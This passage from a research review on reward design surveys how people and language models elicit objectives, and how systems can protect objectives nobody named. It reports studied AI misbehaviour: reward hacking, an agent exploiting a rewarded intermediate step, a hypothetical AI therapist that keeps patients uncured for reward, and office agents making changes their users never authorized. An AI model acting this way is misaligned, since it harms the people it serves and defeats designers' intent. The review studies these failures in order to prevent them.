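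People can also look for objectives by starting from what they value or from the options in front of them. León compared these two approaches in a 1999 experiment, which Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite as evidence that starting from values gives a more inclusive picture. Bond and colleagues also suggest going through the pros and cons of particular alternatives to prompt further objectives, much as the rubric methods find new criteria by comparing two answers.

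Another idea is to make the task more enjoyable. Aubert, McConville and colleagues (2022), in *Gamifying and evaluating problem structuring*, designed a workshop in which people use a card game to generate objectives for wastewater management. They suspected that people think narrowly partly because they lack motivation and a process to guide them. The game had to inform players without telling them what to want. They tried it with ten students in Sweden, mainly to test their evaluation procedure. They call for larger studies with control groups, so it is still unclear whether people generate better objectives with the cards than without them.

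### Language models as interviewers

A skilled interviewer can notice that someone has said nothing about safety and ask about it, as Keeney did with the Seagate executives. Few people have access to a decision analyst, but a language model can ask questions at almost no cost.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, were among the first to test this. They had GPT-4 question people for five minutes about which articles they liked, when it might be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. The model asked either open or yes-or-no questions, or made up cases for the person to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled existing examples. GPT-4 then used each person's answers, paragraph or labels to predict their decisions in new cases.

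The study had 388 participants across all the methods, and the interviews often led to better predictions than the paragraphs or the labels. Participants also said the interviews took less work and raised considerations they hadn't anticipated. Prediction is a better test than counting objectives, because an objective that someone invents to please the interviewer shouldn't help predict their decisions. But the results don't show how much of the improvement came from finding missing objectives. An answer to "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?" both names an attribute and shows how much it matters, so some of the improvement may come from better weights.

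Later work on software suggests that model interviewers tend to miss requirements about style, such as how the product should look. *ReqElicitGym* (2026) measures how many of a client's unstated requirements an interviewer uncovers. Language models did moderately well on content and on how users interact with the software, but almost every model, in almost every setting, uncovered less than 1% of the style requirements. In *LLMREI* (2025), the requirements that a model interviewer drew out best were all about what the software should do.

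About half of that interviewer's questions depended strongly on the client's earlier answers. For example, when the client mentioned managing supplies, the model asked whether the software should track stock, give alerts or place orders. Such questions help with shallow thinking because they explore a subject the client has already raised. They probably help less with subjects that neither side has mentioned. A fixed set of categories, including appearance, might bring up those subjects, though the Swiss results give little reason to expect much from headings alone.

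An interviewer also has to choose which questions to ask. *Is That Clear?* (2026) used GPT-5 to draft 54 questions for six everyday decisions, then kept the 18 that the researchers rated most likely to bring out preferences that could affect the recommendation. The same rule would suit a reward designer choosing questions.

Talking to a model may also change what people want. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants spent up to ten minutes thinking through a decision with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Their reported priorities shifted temporarily towards personal concerns, compared with those of people who only read a fixed text written by the same models. A designer who interviews users this way might record unusually self-centred weights. Since the shift is temporary, the designer could easily check for it by asking again a few days later.

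### Can a model write the master list?

Most decisions have no ready-made master list, but a language model can write one in seconds. *DimSteer* (2026) applies this idea to writing by finding ways a draft could vary, such as being warmer or more direct, and showing them to the writer as controls. The writer may recognize a preference they would not have thought to put into an instruction.

Such lists can have large gaps. Simon and Siebert compared GPT-4o Mini's lists of objectives for six decisions with decision analysts' lists. The model's individual objectives were mostly clear and measurable, but its lists as a whole had median scores of only 2.75 out of 7 for completeness and 3 for avoiding redundancy. Its lists for self-driving cars left out speed and comfort, though most had 15 or 20 items. The model did best on energy policy for a defence department, perhaps because the analysts had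 taken their list from public documents that were also in the model's training data.

Better prompting did more to remove surplus objectives than to find missing ones. A longer prompt that described a good set of objectives barely helped, and an explicit instruction to leave out means objectives had little effect. For two of the decisions, Simon and Siebert also gave the model a set of techniques for thinking of objectives and then an expert's critique of its first list. The lists shrank to six items, and their scores for avoiding redundancy rose from 2 and 2.5 to 5. Completeness rose from 3 to 4 in one case and fell from 5 to 4.5 in the other.

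Most of these results come from a small model, now well out of date, though a few trials with larger models from early 2025 gave broadly similar lists. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič likewise found that ChatGPT and DeepSeek helped collect and organize criteria but applied a formal decision method inconsistently. Current models may well write more complete lists, but they cannot know what a particular person wants unless that person provides some information.

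Seeing the model's list first might anchor people, as the examples may have done with the MBA students. Simon and Siebert therefore recommend that people brainstorm before they look at it, and Bond and colleagues give the same advice about any master list. Neither group tested whether the order matters. Simon and Siebert made up the human list that their demonstration starts from.

A list of 20 objectives leaves less to forget than four examples do, and anchoring on a complete list would do no harm. But the students in the 2008 study also wrote down objectives that were missing from the researchers' master list, and these are the ones people are most likely to miss if they read a list before thinking for themselves. Brainstorming first takes only a few minutes, so it seems worth doing even without proof that it helps. An experiment could test this by giving half the participants the list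 before they brainstorm and half afterwards, then counting the objectives each group writes down that aren't on the list.

### What a longer list costs

All these methods add objectives, and some of the additions will make the reward worse. In the choice among three jobs, B was the best offer, but A came first if the assistant counted pay four times. Suppose the job seeker, urged to add three more objectives, writes "be able to save", "afford a better flat" and "pay off my loan". If each of these depends only on pay, the longer list counts pay four times and puts A first, so an attempt to repair omissions has produced a misweighting.

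Double counting can happen even when nobody adds anything new. In 1988, Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt showed that people tend to give an objective more total weight when it is split into parts, an effect known as splitting bias. A job seeker might divide 100 points equally among four attributes of a job, giving pay 25. If pay is listed as salary and bonus, the same person might give each of the five items 20 points, so pay now gets 40. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues point out in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies* that merging objectives can have the opposite effect, leaving the combined objective with too little weight.

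In the environmental decisions that Marttunen and colleagues work on, lists of objectives often become too long. Specialists describe their own field in great detail, and stakeholders add objectives that favour the option they already prefer. The students who left out half of what mattered to them were working alone on personal decisions, whereas public decisions usually involve many groups, existing sets of indicators and a facilitator who wants to include everyone. A reward designer could face either problem, or both if the list contains twelve versions of helpfulness and nothing about privacy.

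Marttunen and colleagues tried several methods of shortening such lists, using data from two completed decisions. One method is to draw a network that shows which objectives are means to others. Another is to ask stakeholders how relevant each objective is. Statistical methods can also identify objectives that rise and fall together across the available options, or whose weights hardly affect the result.

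Those statistical methods are riskier for a reward than for a single decision. If two objectives are closely correlated across ten possible sewage systems, dropping one will not change the choice among those ten. But training can break such a correlation, as in the earlier example of clarity and accuracy. Leaving out an objective because it seems unimportant is also risky, because the optimizer may push it much lower than it ever fell among the familiar options. Sorting means from ends is safer, since it relies on why people want something rather than on how the current options score.

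### When a means becomes an end

Means objectives cause further trouble when the system acts repeatedly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* with an agent that moves among three states. The ordinary state gives no reward. From there the agent can move to an intermediate state, where it loses one point, and then to a goal state with a large reward, after which it returns to the ordinary state. It can also stay in the ordinary or intermediate state.

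Suppose the goal is worth 100 points, and each attempt to leave the ordinary state succeeds 1% of the time. An agent that keeps moving earns about 0.97 points per turn on average. Now suppose the designer, to reward progress, gives the intermediate step five points instead of minus one. The agent can earn five points every turn by staying there, but only about 1.03 by going on to the goal repeatedly. It therefore stays, and under the true reward it loses one point per turn, which is the worst possible result.

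Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version. They mix the true reward with the value of each state, meaning how much future reward it promises:

proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

Here β is how much the proxy rewards means as if they were ends. However small β is, the agent gets stuck at the intermediate step if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach. The proof covers only this example, but they expect similar trouble wherever people can't reach the goal often and the system can easily repeat a useful step towards it. They imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder that is rewarded each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, an early step in real therapy. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist gets more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever.

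Learning the reward from people's choices has the same problem, because people choose with the future in mind. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables or only want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps by where they lead, the standard method learns the value of each state instead of its reward. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top.

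This matters however a list is lengthened, because many of the additions will be means. "Enhances my resume" was on the internship master list, and Simon and Siebert's model kept producing means objectives even when instructed not to. Designers sometimes reward intermediate steps to speed up learning. Marklund and colleagues note that a method published in 1999 allows this without changing which behaviour is best. A designer can therefore keep means objectives as training aids without treating them as things people want.

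### An order of steps for a reward designer

None of these experiments involved writing a reward, so applying their results to reward design is an inference. The table lists the steps in the order the evidence best supports and shows how far each has been tested.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Have each person write down what the system should achieve, before they see examples, a model's list or sample outputs | Partly tested | Four examples at the start didn't help and may have hurt; nobody has tested a long list shown first |
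| Do this separately with five to nine people whose interests differ, then combine their lists | Partly tested | Enough people for the Swiss decisions, with a master list to help them; separate work before discussion is advice |
| Warn them that about half is usually missing, and ask them to double their lists | Tested for length only | The warning added 2.77 objectives and the highest target 4.87, some perhaps from compliance |
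| Go through categories such as safety, cost, appearance and effects on other people | Weak support | Helped doctoral students at a second attempt; no reliable gain beyond the warning, and little effect in Switzerland |
| Show a master list, and let people tick what they missed | Tested | The only aid that substantially helped the Swiss stakeholders; a list written by a model is untested here |
| Ask why each objective matters, and move the means to a separate list | Inferred | Standard practice in decision analysis; the three-state example shows what can go wrong |
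| Merge duplicates before setting weights, then check the total weight of any objective that appears in parts | Inferred | Experiments support splitting bias, but not this particular remedy |
| Keep a minor objective if the system could make it much worse | Inferred | Follows from the mathematics of incomplete proxies |
| Check whether the added objectives help to predict choices that people made before they saw any list | Untested | The interviews with GPT-4 used prediction as a test, but not on earlier choices |

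## Can a system protect objectives that nobody named?

No tested method for drawing out people's objectives reliably produces a complete list, so anyone who writes a reward should expect it to omit something. There are four main proposals for limiting the damage. The system can leave everything outside its objective unchanged, or people can revise the objective as its effects appear. The system can treat the stated objective as evidence of a fuller one, or designers can rely on what a pretrained language model has already learned about human wishes.

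### Leaving everything else as it was

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimizing an incomplete proxy can drive unmentioned attributes down as far as they will go. Their Proposition 2 considers a robot that somehow keeps those attributes at their starting levels. The human gives it this proxy:

proxy(mentioned attributes) = U(mentioned attributes, all others at their starting levels)

In every state this robot can reach, the proxy equals true utility, so any gain in one is an equal gain in the other.

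Suppose that in their content recommendation system, revenue and engagement start at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a utility of 16. Optimizing only revenue and engagement lowers utility to about 14.1. If diversity and well-being are instead held at 6, the system can still raise revenue and engagement to about 3.7 each, for a utility of 19.5, close to the best possible 20. But holding attributes fixed also rules out worthwhile trades. If revenue and engagement started at 3 each and the others at about 6.4, the system would already be using the whole resource and could not improve anything.

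It is hard to hold attributes fixed when nobody has identified them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the unmentioned attributes as "a presumably large and unknown set". Researchers who study side effects try to get around this by limiting changes to the world as a whole. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains that they usually choose a baseline, often what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and penalize the agent for departing from it.

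In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna and colleagues base the penalty on which states the agent can still reach. A state N steps away has a reachability of γ^N, where γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.73, and a state the agent can no longer reach has a reachability of 0. The agent loses points for making states less reachable than they are under the baseline. A robot that breaks a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so it loses points even though nobody included vases in its objective.

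*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) points out that if the baseline is the world's starting state, the agent is penalized for changes it did not cause. For example, a delivery robot would lose points if it started to rain. A better baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The paper's own method compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalized for each effect only once and can always avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

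A penalty on lost reachability mainly protects attributes that are hard to restore. A recommendation system that could bring back a varied feed in one step could keep the feed monotonous for years and incur almost no penalty. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) adds that two related methods preserve the agent's own options, which may not be the ones people care about. The paper's own method first rules out unacceptable harm and then lets the agent pursue its objective within those limits. This protects more strongly than a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh, but somebody has to define unacceptable harm, and that definition can also be incomplete.

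Designers of software agents can list the changes an agent may make instead of those it must not make. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers specified which changes the user's request authorized, and a program counted nearly all other changes as violations. For example, a request to reply to a customer did not authorize a comment on the linked internal ticket.

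The agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that counted as successful. These figures include ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question before changing anything. For clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. Across all runs, the rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both models usually completed the task.

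A list of permitted changes protects everything else without naming it. However, this requires a record of every change, which is possible on an email server but not on a city street. Checking changes against the list also counts violations without measuring how much harm they do.

Another safeguard is to have the agent ask before it does anything irreversible. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained small models to propose such actions and wait for approval. They count sending an email as irreversible because the recipient may already have read it. The models learned to ask when using the tools from their training but asked much less often with unfamiliar ones. Labelling the unfamiliar tools as destructive helped only a little.

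### Revising the objective as its effects appear

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study a human who can intervene at regular intervals. Each time, the human sees how the world has changed and keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. According to Proposition 3, a human who wants a guarantee against the worst possible robot must switch it off immediately. Otherwise the robot could gain a tiny amount ε of an attribute in the proxy while destroying 1/ε of one left out of it. This raises the proxy but can do enormous harm before the next check, however soon that comes.

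Such a robot destroys far more than it needs to, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it never reduces an attribute more than its proxy gains require. It may still reduce diversity, but only as much as needed to increase revenue or engagement.

With this assumption, Theorem 3 shows which attributes the human should mention. These are the ones with the highest sensitivity (utility gained per unit of the shared resource). Near the current state, any efficient gain in this proxy also raises true utility, because the robot moves the resource to where it is worth more. (The proof also assumes that attributes bring diminishing returns, or at least not increasing ones.)

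In the recommendation example, an attribute is more sensitive the lower it is, so the human should always mention the two lowest. The table shows a system that starts with revenue and engagement as its proxy and takes equally from the other two attributes.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | True utility | What the proxy should mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 16 | Revenue and engagement |
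| 3.7 | 6 | 19.5 | Revenue and engagement |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | Nothing: the system should stop |
| 6 | 3.7 | 19.5 | Diversity and well-being |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | Diversity and well-being |

Proposition 4 shows that if the robot changes the world slowly enough between checks, the human can replace the proxy before it starts to do harm, and utility keeps rising. With two attributes in the proxy, this guarantee lasts until the three most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, which may happen before the robot reaches the best state. The method in Proposition 5 does reach the best state. At each check, the human revises the proxy to mention only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others fixed.

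Humans in this model know how sensitive every attribute is and leave some out of the proxy only because it has limited room. A real designer may have forgotten diversity altogether, and must notice that it is falling before they can add it.

Noticing a falling attribute takes recognition rather than recall. This is encouraging because Bond and colleagues' students recognized many objectives that they had not thought to write down. Someone who would never list "variety" may quickly get bored with a monotonous feed. But the students saw each objective in writing, whereas nothing identifies a falling attribute for the person who has to notice it. Even Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, who were looking for factual errors, missed some.

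The people watching also need to see the effect in time. In the recommendation example, they could be quite slow, because utility falls below its starting value only after diversity and well-being have dropped from 6 to 1. If an agent reduces an energy grid's safety margin, people have much less warning, because they may see no harm until there is a blackout. Marklund and colleagues warn of catastrophe only when objectives are fixed, so revising the objective might avoid the danger, provided people do so in time and the system lets them.

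### Treating the stated reward as evidence

People usually give instructions with ordinary circumstances in mind, and a sensible listener allows for this. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to rewards. In its example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later meets lava, which Alice never thought of, and may drive straight into it if it takes her reward literally.

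Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, not as a definition of it. The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they test:

probability of the stated reward ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in testing)

Here β measures how much the robot trusts the designer. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer from the stated reward which true rewards Alice might have had in mind. Since the test maps had no lava, a reward that penalizes lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. Her choice therefore gives the robot no evidence about lava, so it stays uncertain.

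The robot then has to act cautiously on this uncertainty. Suppose a route across one square of lava takes four steps, a detour takes ten, and each step loses the robot one point. The robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely. The average lava weight is zero, so a robot that maximizes its average score takes the short route. A cautious robot compares the worst cases, −14 for the short route and −10 for the detour, and takes the detour.

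In simulations, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. Some did so without a lava sensor, using only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when the designer's reward scored a classifier's labels (dirt, grass or target) instead of the raw measurements. The literal robots did worse because the classifier could label lava as a target. The other robots had a harder inference to make, because the labels are not a weighted sum of the measurements.

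Worst-case planning avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The method also needs a reference point, such as the robot staying where it is, so the problem of choosing a baseline remains. It can infer the true reward only if that reward is among the candidates, and the experiments used only rewards that were weighted sums of features.

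The method protects attributes that played no part in Alice's tests, but not necessarily ones she overlooked while testing. If a delivery robot scratched parked cars in testing and its designer kept the reward, the robot would infer that scratches probably don't matter much. That conclusion is wrong if the designer never looked at the cars.

Testing in more varied situations would help. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each environment, and the method combines them into one. A designer writing a reward for a volcanic island is more likely to think of lava. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot asks the designer further questions to reduce its uncertainty.

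Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, drop the assumption that the stated reward already works well in testing. They keep it but learn a correction:

new reward = stated reward + correction

Their method trains a system on the current reward, then shows people its behaviour next to that of a reference system, such as one that imitates past practice, and asks which is better. The method leaves the stated reward mostly unchanged if it agrees with people's choice. Otherwise, it is biased towards lowering the reward for the rejected behaviour rather than raising the reward for the chosen one. The method thus treats the stated reward as evidence and also revises it as effects appear.

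One test used Pan and colleagues' pandemic proxy, which omits the political cost of restrictions. After two corrections, the new method did substantially better than every competing method on this task and two of the other three. It eventually outperformed the reference system on all four. But training much longer on the corrected reward for diabetes treatment eventually made the results worse.

A program made all the choices using the true reward, so every simulated choice reflected political cost. Human raters comparing two lockdown schedules might overlook it. The experiments show that comparisons can restore a missing attribute if the people making them take it into account.

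### Learning a missing attribute from a correction

People can also physically correct a robot. Suppose a robot carries coffee over a laptop, and its owner pushes the arm away. The robot can try to explain the push by changing the weights of its existing attributes, which roboticists call features. If no change of weights explains the push, the robot is probably missing a feature.

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), Bobu, Tomlin and colleagues have the robot ask for help at that point. The person guides the arm from where the missing feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to where it is weak. A neural network learns a quantity that falls steadily along these paths, and the robot adds it to the reward. The method needed less data than learning a whole reward from demonstrations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) found that the rewards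 also generalized better.

A push may be unexplained because an existing feature has failed, rather than because one is missing. If somebody moves the laptop, for example, the robot's laptop feature may fail in the new position. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has the robot check whether a known feature would have explained the same push if the object were still in its old position. If so, the robot repairs that feature instead of adding a duplicate.

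One push of the robot's arm can also have several explanations, because moving the arm away from the laptop also moves it away from the table edge and lengthens its path. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) replay the same robot motion while the person moves objects in a virtual scene. If moving the laptop makes the motion acceptable, the laptop must have been the problem.

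The researchers tested this with a cup next to the laptop. None of their models could learn from corrections to the robot's path that only the laptop mattered. When the laptop moved, one model learned a feature close to the correct one, while others marked too wide an area as dangerous. The researchers made all the corrections themselves and have not yet studied how other people would use the system.

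Both kinds of correction are better suited to protecting a laptop than community well-being, because the person has to notice the problem and the robot's measurements have to contain the missing attribute in some form.

### What a pretrained model already knows

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so a user may not need to state every objective. For example, a model asked to plan a trip to China may mention visas even if the user didn't.

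Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested how reliably models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They compiled 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements for its task, and the researchers checked whether the answers also met the other ten. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. Models did this more often for format requirements (70.7%) than for requirements that apply only in some situations (22.9%), such as warning travellers about the weather.

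The researchers counted a requirement as failed even if the model met it in 95% of its answers. They also kept any requirement that at least one of three annotators considered important, without asking users which ones they cared about. These figures therefore do not mean that models forget 59% of what users want. Still, the models' weakness on conditional requirements is worrying, because people also tend to think of these requirements only when the condition arises.

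The models' behavior was also not very stable. Between versions of the same model, 5.9% of unstated requirements became more than 20 percentage points less likely to be met, almost twice the share for stated ones. From May to August 2024, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to make its answers easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for this. Stating every requirement in the prompt doesn't fully solve the problem, because the models followed stated requirements up to 19% less well as the number of requirements grew.

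In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested agents on a simulated phone, where a mistake can do more damage. A user who says "Delete old documents to free up space" presumably wants to keep active projects and files that have no backup. The best of 16 models met every requirement in 48.3% of 205 such scenarios. GPT-5 did so in 44.9%, GPT-5.1 in 20.5% and GPT-5.2 in 33.7%, so newer versions were not always better.

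The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so these figures overstate how often agents fail on ordinary requests. The agents also couldn't ask the user questions. The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 is more informative because the researchers used both to select the scenarios. The newer model did worse. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and current ones may do much better.

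Agents can do better if they look for what a request leaves unsaid. In *AURA* (2026), an agent that answered literally covered 22% of users' unstated needs, one that could look things up covered 73%, and one that also inferred the user's intention first covered 80%. Most of the gain therefore did not come from inferring intentions.

### Does training on an incomplete reward wear this away?

If a pretrained model already pursues many unstated objectives, the reward may not need to include them. But training on that reward could make the model neglect them.

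*An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) comes closest to testing this directly. The researchers trained small models of four sizes to stop revealing information about particular subjects. With a narrow reward based on wording, the two smallest models refused almost everything and kept essentially no helpfulness on the broader topic. The two larger models stayed more helpful but revealed more of what they were supposed to withhold. With a reward based on a rubric, all four models kept helpfulness near its maximum while revealing little.

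Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical model on rubrics, and it also lost qualities it had before training, above all conciseness, but its safety rating hardly changed. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training with a reward model did not reduce accuracy.

So erosion happens, but not to every attribute or in every training run. An attribute seems most at risk when neglecting it raises the score, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's mathematics predicts. For example, a longer medical answer can meet more criteria, but dangerous advice usually earns no extra points. All these experiments used small models, so they can't show how much the largest ones lose.

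Once designers identify a neglected attribute, they can reward it directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for saying "I don't know", a response that earns nothing when only correct answers are rewarded. A moderate reward for this response reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

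To protect attributes that nobody has identified, developers mostly penalise the trained model for moving away from the original, much as a side-effect penalty discourages changes to the outside world. However, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that such a penalty limits how much the model changes, not the direction of the change. A model can still become as wordy as the penalty allows. The penalty also preserves the original model's faults as well as its strengths, so if the original never warned travellers about the weather, staying close to it will not help.
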